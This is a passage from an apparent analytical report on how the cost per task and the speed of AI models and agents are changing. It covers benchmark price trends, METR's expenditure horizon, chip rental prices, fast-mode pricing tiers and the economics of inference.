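
The result applies when the budget is fixed, as it is for the lone criminal with $1,000. For an employer comparing an agent's cost with a worker's wage, the budget should grow with the length of the job. AISI derived its relationship only from software and hacking tasks, using the cheapest successful run by any model, so it describes the least an agent might need rather than its typical cost.

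Outside cybersecurity, the value of a larger budget varies widely. AISI researchers tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, as McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, describe. For five of the benchmarks, they compared the score at the highest budget that testers usually allow with the score at a larger one:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
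|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | work on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | programming | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

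Scores on the two programming-related benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual token limits were already high. But HealthBench scores barely changed even with more than 600 times as many tokens. If a model cannot give good medical advice at the usual token limit, a forecaster has little reason to expect it to do so at a much higher one. In mathematics, a model may succeed in an expensive run well before it shows the ability in ordinary tests. The FrontierMath figure is less certain than the others because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

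Some of these gains depend on feedback that a real user might not have. In half of the runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Even without feedback, they counted a question as solved if any of the model's answers was right. Someone who has to pick one answer would get fewer correct answers for the same money, so such a test understates the cost per success for most uses.

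### When the work includes experiments

Some tasks have better and worse results rather than a right answer, and the agent may have to pay for experiments as well as tokens. In July 2026, METR proposed another measure for these tasks, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the amount of money at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person with smaller budgets and less with larger ones. In the invented table of scores and costs, the expenditure horizon is somewhere between $400 and $600.

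METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Two leading contributors told METR that six of their improvements took about 140 hours in all and reduced the time by a total of 9.8%. METR combined these interviews with a language model's estimates of the effort behind other entries, and concluded that a further 1% gain takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

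Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and run experiments on 32 chips. Training times vary between runs, which can make a useless change look like progress, so METR ran each promising solution at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no progress, and their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, improved on the record by about 1.5% in total, whereas $10,000 of human work would have improved it by about 4%.

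Experiments accounted for around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If they make up 80% of a $10,000 run, free tokens would reduce the bill only to $8,000. METR expects better agent software to waste less on experiments, but it doubts that this would greatly change the horizons or the largest gain the agents could reach. The main obstacle to a 4% improvement was that the agents ran out of good ideas, and a forecast based on falling costs would not account for that.

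The dollar figures are much less certain than the ranking of old and new models. Opus 4.8's horizon drops from $3,300 to $120 if a 1% gain costs $1,000 of human work, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The true human cost may well be above $2,500, because METR left out the research papers that inspired some entries and the time contributors spent just thinking about the problem, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year.

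The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8, and half of that from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was good enough to accept. Several rejected changes worked only because the agents had fitted them to the contest's exact target. Counting only the accepted gains raises the cost of each 1% of speedup by about two thirds for Opus 4.8 and doubles it for GPT-5.5.

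## Estimating how fast the cost will fall

Published estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. If an ability must become 30 times cheaper before anyone can use it, the wait would be many years at the slowest rate and six months at the fastest. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers tracked different prices.

### Two prices that move in opposite directions

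The *price at fixed performance* is the lowest price of getting a given benchmark score on a given date. The *frontier price* is the price of running the model with the best score on that date. Suppose the best score on a test is 60, and the model that achieved it costs $100 to run. A year later, another model scores 60 for $15, and the new best score is 75, from a model that costs $500 to run. The price of scoring 60 has fallen almost sevenfold, while the frontier price has risen fivefold.

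The delay formula needs the price at fixed performance, because the forecaster is waiting for an ability that has already been demonstrated to become cheap. The frontier price matters for abilities that no system has shown yet, because it affects what they will cost when they first appear.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured both in *The Price of Progress*. They collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from old copies of the website of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices, and used the cheapest provider for each model. From Epoch AI's benchmark records, they took each model's score and the number of tokens it used on three tests: GPQA-Diamond (PhD-level science questions), OTIS Mock AIME (contest mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified. They multiplied tokens by price to get the cost of running the whole test.

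They then fitted this equation to each test:

log(price of running the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time + error

The logit of a score is ln(score / (1 − score)). It stretches the scale near the top, so going from 90% to 95% counts as a bigger improvement than going from 50% to 55%. The term with *b* allows for better scores costing more, so *c* measures how the price changes in a year between models with the same score. With natural logarithms and time in years, the price falls each year by a factor of e^(−c). On GPQA-Diamond, *c* was about −1.67, so the price fell about 5.3-fold per year.

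| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval | Price points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 53 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x | 0.68x to 32x | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a 5x to 10x fall in price each year, but the intervals are much wider. On GPQA-Diamond, a 30-fold fall could take anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. On SWE-bench Verified, the interval extends down to a factor of 0.68, which would mean that the price rises by almost half each year. The evidence is weakest for programming, which many AI timelines depend on.

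The table also leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer who cares about cost would not choose it. With every model included, the falls were 3.8x, 7.0x and 1.6x. The faster figures suit a buyer who shops around and switches models readily, while a company that stays with one supplier should expect slower falls.

Meanwhile, the frontier price rose between 3x and 18x a year on the three tests. These figures are rough, because only five to seven models set a record on each test during the period. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task on the ARC-AGI puzzles at its most expensive setting.

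If the frontier price keeps rising, later abilities will start further above a fixed cost limit. If it triples each year, an ability that first appears a year from now would initially cost three times as much as one that appears today. With the cost of each ability then falling tenfold a year, that would add almost six months to the delay. An 18-fold yearly rise in the frontier price would add 15 months. But in the reply to Ord, software agents' costs showed no such rise relative to people's, so the problem may be limited to tests on which models reason longer and longer about the same questions.

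Higher spending also contributes to the capability trends that forecasters extrapolate. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA-Diamond constant, scores improved only about half as fast, though the slowdown was under 20% on the other two tests. Forecasters who extend a trend like the one on GPQA-Diamond to predict when a capability will first be demonstrated are assuming that spending per question will keep growing.

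### Why Epoch AI's 2025 estimate is so much higher

The AI 2027 forecasters drew on a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI of a much faster decline. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. For each of six benchmarks, it chose scores that had set records, listed the successively cheaper models that matched each score, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their prices. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when it set a score on GPQA-Diamond in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, beat that score at $0.12 per million tokens. According to the fitted line, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year.

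Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figures. They priced whole benchmark runs, while Epoch AI compared prices per token and left out reasoning models, which use many more tokens per question. Their data starts in April 2024, so it misses any unusually fast price cuts in the market's first years. They also had almost ten times as many models for each benchmark as Epoch AI did.

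A later starting date doesn't explain the gap between the two studies unless prices fell much more slowly during 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI found its fastest falls after January 2024, and removing earlier models raised its median from 50x to 200x, so a later start would otherwise widen the gap. The difference between measuring token prices and the cost of whole runs also explains only part of it. Epoch AI checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the test and found similar falls, with the largest discrepancy being 200x against 400x.

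The 900x figure probably depends heavily on the small number of models behind it. It comes from four models that matched GPT-4o's GPQA-Diamond score of 53% between May and December 2024. The price fell about 62-fold in those seven months, which extrapolates to 900x over a full year on the fitted line. The last and cheapest of the four, Phi 4, scored exactly 53%. Two testers' scores for the same model on this benchmark typically differed by about three points, so Phi 4 could easily have scored below the threshold. Refitting the line with Phi 4 replaced by the next two models in Epoch AI's data to reach the score more cheaply gives roughly 150x a year.

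Epoch AI has since become more cautious. In its February 2026 newsletter, it estimated that the cost was falling "very roughly" 5x to 10x a year, and acknowledged that its older estimate ignored reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to models trained to do well on benchmarks. The newsletter's example is a score of about 27% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to reach it in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months, or about 5x a year.

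The slowest published estimates come from tracking prices within a class of product. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted models by their price per million input tokens and estimated how long each class took to halve in price. Economy models (under $0.50) took 1.10 years, the middle class took 1.55 years and flagships (over $5) took 3.59 years. These correspond to yearly falls of 1.9x, 1.6x and 1.2x. The trends fit the data poorly, and the flagship trend explained just 3% of the variation in price.

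Sorting models by price also hides much of the fall in prices. A model that drops from $6 to $4 leaves the flagship class, so its price cut doesn't appear in the flagship trend. The trend also compares models with different abilities, since a flagship sold in 2026 can do far more than one sold in 2023. Du's rates may help a company budget for always buying a model near the top of the range, but they are not suitable for estimating when a particular ability will become cheap.

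### Algorithms, hardware and competition

Gundlach and colleagues divide the fall into three parts, which multiply together:

yearly fall in price = algorithms × hardware × competition

To separate the effect of better algorithms from those of cheaper hardware and changing profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies offer the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the chips cost. With these models, the price of reaching a given score fell 4.6x a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7x a year on the mathematics test. The researchers then divided by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, using an older Epoch AI estimate that a given amount of chip performance costs 30% less each year. That leaves a fall of just over 3x a year from better algorithms.

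"Algorithms" here means any way of getting the same score with less computation. One is distillation, in which developers train a small model on a stronger model's output. Another is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a model for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, as Du notes, which cuts the computation about 18-fold.

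The 3x figure is what remains after removing the effects of hardware and competition, so it also includes any gain from training models to do well on the test. It also depends on which models are included. With all open-weight models included, the price on GPQA-Diamond fell only 1.2x a year, less than the improvement in hardware alone.

Comparing the overall fall with the fall for open-weight models gives an estimate of the effect of competition. The overall fall was only about 1.15 times as fast as the open-weight fall on GPQA-Diamond, but 2.5 times as fast on the mathematics test. The confidence intervals overlap so much that neither figure is reliable, but competition could account for much of the difference between a 5x and a 10x rate.

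Each part could slow down for its own reasons. For algorithms, the main worry is that small models may be limited in what they can do. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that below some size a model probably cannot have strong general abilities as an agent, however well its developers distil it. It also says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities. If so, the price of reaching a given benchmark score could keep falling after the price of reliable work has levelled off.

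Hardware improves in bursts. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The gain was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Gundlach and colleagues' data mostly come from that second period, so they may have attributed to algorithms some gains that came from better chips. If hardware improved 1.9-fold a year, the improvement on GPQA-Diamond attributed to algorithms would drop from 3.2x to 2.4x. The true correction is probably smaller, because providers also keep running their older chips.

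These figures are purchase prices for chips, but many providers rent them, and rents rose in 2026. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates by about 30% from 1 June, and Amazon raised the price of reserved blocks of computing by about 20% from 1 July, according to 潘, in *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏*. The article, from a Chinese financial outlet, attributes the increases to shortages of components, especially memory. Nebius then raised its rates for four Nvidia chips by another 17% to 21% from October, as Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in newly sold computing capacity at about 2.5x a year in October 2026, so demand must have grown even faster than supply.

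A long chip shortage would slow the fall in cost. If algorithms cut costs threefold a year and chips become 30% cheaper each year, the total cost falls about 4.3x a year and a 30-fold fall takes 28 months. If chip rents instead rise 20% a year, the total cost falls only 2.5x a year and the same 30-fold fall takes almost 45 months.

Forecasters who use chip rental prices should use the same measure throughout. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two rental prices for Nvidia's H100. An index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. A forecaster who switched from the first measure to the second would record a rise of almost 30% even if neither price had changed.

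Chips' ability to run agents may also improve faster than their rated speed. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6x. Each unit of rated computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, which would offset a sizeable rise in chip rental prices.

### Why a price cut is not always a cost cut

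A provider can lower its prices without lowering its costs. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, on 26 June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then cut both prices by 80% on 30 July. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) points out that without the cut, Luna would have done worse than the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task.

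If costs fall 5x a year, an 80% cut should take a year, but this one came after 34 days. OpenAI may have found a cheaper way to run the model in that time, but a lower profit margin probably explains much of the cut. A forecaster who fitted a trend to the two prices would greatly overestimate how fast costs fall.

DeepSeek had caused a similar break in the market before. Du finds that the trend in token prices changed in May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 launched at $0.14 per million input tokens and GPT-4o cut the price of GPT-4-level ability from $30 to $5. In early 2025, DeepSeek sold its reasoning model R1 for $0.55, against $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du concludes that reasoning models were expensive because of market power, since no firm could profitably sell at $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. The argument is suggestive, but R1 may have been cheaper to run than o1, and DeepSeek may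 not have been making a profit.

Providers can cut prices by reducing their margins only until those margins are gone. After that, they need lower costs to cut prices further without a loss. Du's index of the quality that buyers get for their money is weak evidence of a slowdown, although it rose about fourfold during 2024 and then only 3.5% from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025. The index implies a total gain of about ninefold from early 2023 to late 2025, while Du also reports that cost at equal quality fell 99.3%, or more than 140-fold, over the same period. The threefold fall on FrontierMath during 2025 is also inconsistent with a standstill.

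Prices can also go up. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, October 2026) reported that token prices had tumbled in recent months. But *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese log of official price changes, shows Google's Gemini 4 prices doubling on 1 December to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Prices for two of Google's cheaper Flash models are due to double on 1 January 2027. For a buyer who needs Gemini 4 itself, a doubling cancels about three and a half months of price declines at 10x a year, or five months at 5x. The price of a given level of performance rises only if no rival offers it at the old price.

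Studies of falling prices mostly miss such price rises. Epoch AI's method adds a model to the trend only when it is cheaper than every earlier model. Gundlach and colleagues saw some price rises in their data but left them out because most came from cheap providers dropping old models. Excluding price rises makes sense for measuring technical progress, but it leaves out a risk to any business that relies on one particular model.

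Whether price or cost matters depends on who runs the model. An outside buyer pays the price, so the right rate is the overall one of 10x a year, which includes the effect of competition. An AI company that uses its own model for research pays for chips and electricity, and a price war doesn't lower those costs. Milestones such as the superhuman coder depend on how many agents a company can run on its own chips, so the open-weight rate of about 4.6x a year is a better guide for them than 10x.

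### Why newly reached scores get cheaper fastest

Gundlach and colleagues also sorted models into groups by their GPQA-Diamond score. The price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the top group, but by a factor of only 1.7 a year in the bottom group.

One likely reason is that the first model to reach a high score is rarely efficient. Its developers wanted the record, and they may have used a larger model or longer reasoning than the score required. Other developers can then train smaller models on its output and compete for its customers. The models in the bottom group had already been through this process. A fall of 1.7x a year is not much more than hardware improvements alone would produce.

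Part of the difference may also be a statistical effect. A recently reached score has a short price history, so one low-priced early model can dominate the estimate, as Phi 4 did in Epoch AI's data. The 31x figure is therefore probably too high, though both studies found that prices fell faster at higher scores.

A newly demonstrated ability starts out in the position of the top group, so its cost may fall very fast at first and more slowly later. Forecasters can allow for this by using a different rate for each year. Suppose the cost of the $3,000 task from the start of this report falls 31-fold in the first year and fivefold in the second. It would reach $30 after about 21 months, compared with 34 months if it fell fivefold every year.

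The slowdown matters much more for a strict requirement. On the same schedule, the task's cost takes about five and a half years to fall to $3, while a forecaster who assumed the 31x rate would continue would expect that in two years. The schedule is a guess, because the groups show how different scores behaved over the same 20 months rather than how one score behaved as it aged. Still, a fast early rate is more reliable for predicting a tenfold fall in cost than a thousandfold one.

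### Choosing a rate

This table shows how long a cost would take to fall 30-fold at each of several steady rates:

| Yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | Time for a 30-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | lowest GPQA-Diamond scores | 77 months |
| 3x | algorithms alone | 37 months |
| 5x | lower end of Gundlach and colleagues' range | 25 months |
| 10x | upper end of that range | 18 months |
| 50x | Epoch AI's median from 2025 | 10 months |

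For an outside buyer who wants short answers to difficult questions, a rate of 5x to 10x is the most defensible starting estimate. The 50x rate has little support now that Epoch AI itself prefers a lower figure, but it is still possible in the first few months after a record.

A forecast should use a range of rates drawn from work that resembles the task, because estimates for even very similar problems can differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier results from Erol and colleagues, who found that the cost per success fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and by a factor of 3.2 a year on AIME 2024. Gundlach and colleagues' own figure for AIME-style problems was 11.7. A 30-fold fall in cost would take 35 months at a factor of 3.2 a year and 17 months at 11.7.

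The range should be wider still for long agent tasks. Agents accounted for 79% of the tokens sent through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers' models, in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) also reports that agents reread their own work dozens or hundreds of times. Providers charge less for these *cached* tokens, which the model has already processed, but agents reread so many that they can still make up most of the bill.

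Suppose an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna rereads 50,000 tokens of earlier work 100 times and writes 20,000 new tokens. At Luna's reduced prices, the rereading costs 10 cents and the writing about 2.4 cents. Software that rereads less would cut this bill more than a lower price for output tokens would. A benchmark of single questions would not show this saving.

Gundlach and colleagues had no historical prices for cached tokens. They ignored these tokens on GPQA-Diamond, where they cost little, and used current prices throughout on SWE-bench Verified, where they were a significant part of the cost. The SWE-bench Verified prices are therefore the least certain in the study. That benchmark also has the fewest price points, and it is the only one in the study that resembles agent work.

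A forecaster may still have to use a benchmark rate for a long agent task because nothing better is available, and should say so. A central rate of 5x a year, with a range from 2x to 15x, would be reasonable. Across that range, a 30-fold fall would take between 15 months and almost five years.

Measuring the rate directly is better where time allows. The forecaster runs the same tasks at two dates, each time with the cheapest system that meets the standard, and compares the cost per success. A fall from $40 to $16 in six months is 2.5-fold, or 6.25-fold a year. Short intervals magnify errors, though. If the second cost were really $20, the yearly rate would be only 4-fold, and a 30-fold fall would take 29 months instead of 22.

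## Estimating how fast the system can be made to run

An AI can be cheap enough for a use and still take too long. To estimate how long slowness will delay that use, a forecaster needs to know how long a task takes now and how quickly that time will shrink. Both are harder to estimate than cost, partly because some of the wait isn't caused by the model.

### Where the time goes

An agent's time on a task has three parts:

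time per task = steps × wait for first token + tokens written / tokens per second + waiting for tools, tests and experiments

Suppose an agent writes 20,000 tokens at 60 tokens per second, which takes about 5.6 minutes, and then runs a two-hour test. The whole task takes nearly 126 minutes. A chip that generates tokens ten times as fast cuts the writing to about half a minute but doesn't shorten the test, so the task still takes almost 121 minutes. If the test took only ten minutes, the same chip would shorten the task by about a third.

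A model has to process its whole input before it can write the first token, which makes the user wait. Vercel, a company that routes requests to AI models, lists a median wait of 1.1 seconds for the fast version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which then writes 84 tokens per second. That wait matters little in a chat, but an agent that stops to use a tool 200 times spends 220 seconds waiting for first tokens. If the agent writes 20,000 tokens in total, the writing takes another 238 seconds, so writing ten times as fast would save less than half of the combined time.

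Forecasters should time each part of a run separately, because the total alone does not show how much time a faster model could save.

### Why speed costs money

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters (the billions of numbers set in training) from memory and do arithmetic with them. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) worked out what this implies for speed and price.

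A single Nvidia H100 chip reads 3.3 trillion bytes per second, so one pass through a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes 21 milliseconds. Each new token needs a pass, so no user can get more than about 47 tokens per second. However, one pass can serve a *batch*, the group of users whose next tokens the chip calculates together. By Erdil's formula, the arithmetic takes no longer than the reading until the batch reaches about 300 users. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a single user would pay about $12 per million tokens, while 300 users would each pay about 4 cents per million. This idealised case ignores the memory that each user's conversation needs.

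On that one chip, serving fewer than 300 users raises the price without making anyone's output faster. To go faster, the provider splits the model across several chips so that each has less to read. The chips then have to exchange partial results about four times in each layer, or about 320 times per token for a model of this size, which typically has 80 layers. Erdil assumes that each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, however little data it carries. The exchanges alone take more than 2 milliseconds per token, which would limit the model to about 460 tokens per second even if reading and arithmetic took no time. Adding chips also makes each exchange slower, so beyond some number, more chips reduce the speed.

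When several chips share the work, batch size affects speed because the data they exchange and the conversation memory they read both grow with the number of users. Fast service therefore means many chips shared by few users, each of whom pays for a larger part of the hardware. Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)* describes Anthropic's fast mode as the same model with more computation allocated to each request.

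Erdil's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, show how steep the trade-off between speed and price can become. Eight H100s serving 58 users give each user 61 tokens per second at $1.31 per million tokens. The highest speed this hardware can reach at any price is 122 tokens per second, with 48 chips serving a single user. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $220 per million tokens, or nearly 170 times the price for twice the speed. Adding a few more users would probably reduce the speed only slightly and cut the price severalfold.

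The limit comes mostly from the delay in each exchange. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's work, notes that without such delays a provider could quadruple the speed each time it doubled the cost per token. Faster memory helps, but speed grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Erdil checked this against Groq, whose specialised chips have about 24 times the H100's memory bandwidth. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, and Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the best on Nvidia chips.

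Long conversations are an exception, and they are common in agent work. With 100,000 tokens of earlier text, Mistral Large 2, another open-weight model, must read 36 gigabytes of stored conversation for every token it writes. This alone costs about $6 per million tokens on H100s. A larger batch doesn't spread this cost, because each user has a different conversation. Speed and price estimates based on short prompts can therefore be far too optimistic for an agent that has been working for hours.

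### What faster service costs now

The main AI labs now sell the same model at several speeds. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists standard prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Its fast mode runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. When Anthropic introduced fast mode in early 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported a price six times the standard rate for the same 2.5-fold gain on Claude Opus 4.6.

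OpenAI goes further with a tier called Ultrafast, which generates tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard tier, according to Harris (2026) in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*. OpenAI charges six times the standard rate for it on GPT-6 Astra, according to its price list, *Flagship models*. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, it charges three times the standard rate until 28 February 2027 and six times from 1 March, so the current price looks like an introductory offer.

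For each tier, the table gives the premium per unit of speed, which is the price multiple divided by the speed multiple. A premium below 1 means that speed rises by a larger factor than price. The last column gives the extra spending needed to save an hour of waiting. This figure assumes a standard speed of 60 tokens per second and counts only output tokens.

| Service | Price multiple | Top speed multiple | Premium per unit of speed | Extra cost per hour saved |
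|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode, at launch | 6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | $45 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 fast mode | 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | $14 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | $62 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra Ultrafast, to February 2027 | 3 | 8 (assumed) | 0.38 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra Ultrafast, from March 2027 | 6 | 8 (assumed) | 0.75 | $49 |

For example, Fable 5.2 would write 216,000 tokens in an hour at standard speed, for $8.64. In fast mode, the same output would take 24 minutes and cost $17.28. The buyer would pay an extra $8.64 to save 36 minutes, or about $14 per hour saved.

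All of these figures are well below the $120 an hour or more that a software engineer costs, so any tier can pay for itself while an engineer is waiting for the answer. When nobody is waiting, the extra speed may have no value. Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks. OpenAI discounts GPT-6.2 Astra's token prices for eligible background work by 30% with a two-hour completion window and by 40% with an eight-hour window.

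The premium for an agent can be higher than the table suggests. The earlier text that agents reread also costs more at the faster tiers. Anthropic's fast and standard modes keep separate caches, so someone who switches to fast mode partway through a conversation pays the full input price for everything so far.

Specialised chips offer the highest speeds. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, on plate-sized chips from Cerebras. It writes more than 1,000 tokens per second. By comparison, *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's standard speed at 68. In August, *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most intelligent model at the time, could write up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, 14 times its standard speed. Only selected customers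 could use this mode, and OpenAI planned to widen access as capacity grew. When forecasting widespread use, a speed available to only a few customers is closer to a first demonstration than to general availability.

The Ultrafast tier for GPT-6 Astra, introduced later, runs on Nvidia's ordinary Blackwell chips. Its eightfold speedup is larger than Erdil's H100 figures would suggest. Harris attributes the speedup to software that OpenAI's own models helped optimise, but the standard tier may also run well below the speed the chips allow. Erdil treated some communication delays as fixed, so ceilings calculated from that work may be too low for newer chips and software.

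Advertised speeds are maximums. If 750 tokens per second is 14 times GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed, the standard speed is about 54 tokens per second, and a 2.5-fold gain would give about 134. But in *Fast mode for API Customers*, OpenAI commits to only 80 tokens per second for that model, 99% of the time. Estimates for uses with strict time limits should therefore assume about 1.5 times the standard speed.

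### One fast agent or many slower ones

A company that needs more work done can also run more copies of an agent. Suppose a project has 30 tasks that each take a person one day. An agent that works 30 times as fast as a person finishes them all in a day. Thirty agents working at human speed can do the same, but only if the tasks are independent. If each task needs the result of the one before, the 30 agents take 30 days, because only one can work at a time.

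Most projects fall somewhere in between. If the parts that can run side by side divide perfectly among the copies, the gain is:

speedup from copies = 1 / (share done in order + remaining share / number of copies)

Under Amdahl's law, the share of work that has to happen in order limits how much parallel copies of an agent can speed up a project. If that share is a tenth, 30 copies finish the project 7.7 times as fast, and a million copies could not make it more than 10 times as fast. If it is half, 30 copies do not quite double the speed. The formula overstates the speedup because it leaves out the time agents spend reading each other's work and resolving conflicts.

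Running many copies of an agent is much easier than making one agent run very fast. Thirty agents can share one batch, so a chip reads the model's parameters once for all of them, while a single very fast agent needs many chips that do almost nothing else. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. A company may therefore have all the copies it can use long before it has one agent that works 30 times as fast as an engineer.

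This is why Lifland and Jurkovic require both for the superhuman coder. AI 2027 also uses a formula to convert speed into copies, but any such conversion rate depends on how much of the work must be done in sequence.

Research often has to happen in sequence because each round of experiments builds on the last. OpenAI's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results in the morning. With Ultrafast, the company sees them moving to several rounds in a working day. Running more copies of the model could have produced more experiments each night, but the researchers would still have had one round per day. A faster model allows more rounds only if the model's own work, rather than the experiments, was taking all night.

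### Other ways to finish sooner

A model that needs fewer tokens finishes sooner, even if it writes no faster. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra achieved stronger results than earlier models in several evaluations while writing substantially fewer tokens. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a further reduction on demanding tasks. Users can also lower a model's effort level. Anthropic suggests combining this with fast mode for straightforward tasks, but on a hard task the model may then not meet the required standard.

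Smaller models also generate text faster. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. Starting from 400 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model, the rule predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter model. These predictions matched the fastest services on Nvidia chips at the time. Distilling a model to a tenth of its size cuts the arithmetic per token tenfold but, by this rule, makes the model only about 3.2 times as fast.

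*Speculative decoding* uses a small model to speed up a large one. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one, and the small model continues from there. The acceptance rule ensures that the output is as good as if the large model had written every token. In Erdil's model, speculative decoding with 80% of drafted tokens accepted speeds up Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second and raises the cost per token by only 12%. Providers already had good reason to use the method in 2025, so forecasters should not double the speed of a current service to account for it.

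Parallel attempts save time when success is partly luck and a program can check the results. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an agent that retries until it succeeds needs ten attempts on average. Running 29 attempts at once gives a 95% chance of at least one success in the time of a single attempt, but the buyer pays for all 29, almost three times the average cost of running them one after another until one succeeds.

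### How fast speed is improving

The evidence on speed is much weaker than the evidence on price. Gundlach and colleagues measured the fall in price using what they describe as the largest dataset of prices for running benchmarks. The speed figures above come mostly from companies describing their own products, often as "up to" some number. Because these figures are few and cover different models on different tasks, they can't be used to fit a trend.

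As with price, the speed of the newest models is a poor guide to speed at fixed performance, because developers can use better chips and methods to run a more capable model at the same speed. Speed at fixed performance could therefore have improved between February and August 2026, even though standard speeds were 68 tokens per second for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and about 54 for the later GPT-5.6 Sol in August.

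The trend in tokens needed for similar performance looks much better. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, token use fell enough over eight months that the work would be more than eight times as fast at the same writing speed. OpenAI has also reported stronger results from fewer tokens. These cases may be unusually favourable, since companies and analysts tend to pick striking examples.

Newer chips contribute little to speed. Erdil estimates that each new generation of Nvidia chips from the V100 to the H100 raised speed by around 25% at a fixed cost per token. Generations are two to three years apart, so that is about 10% a year.

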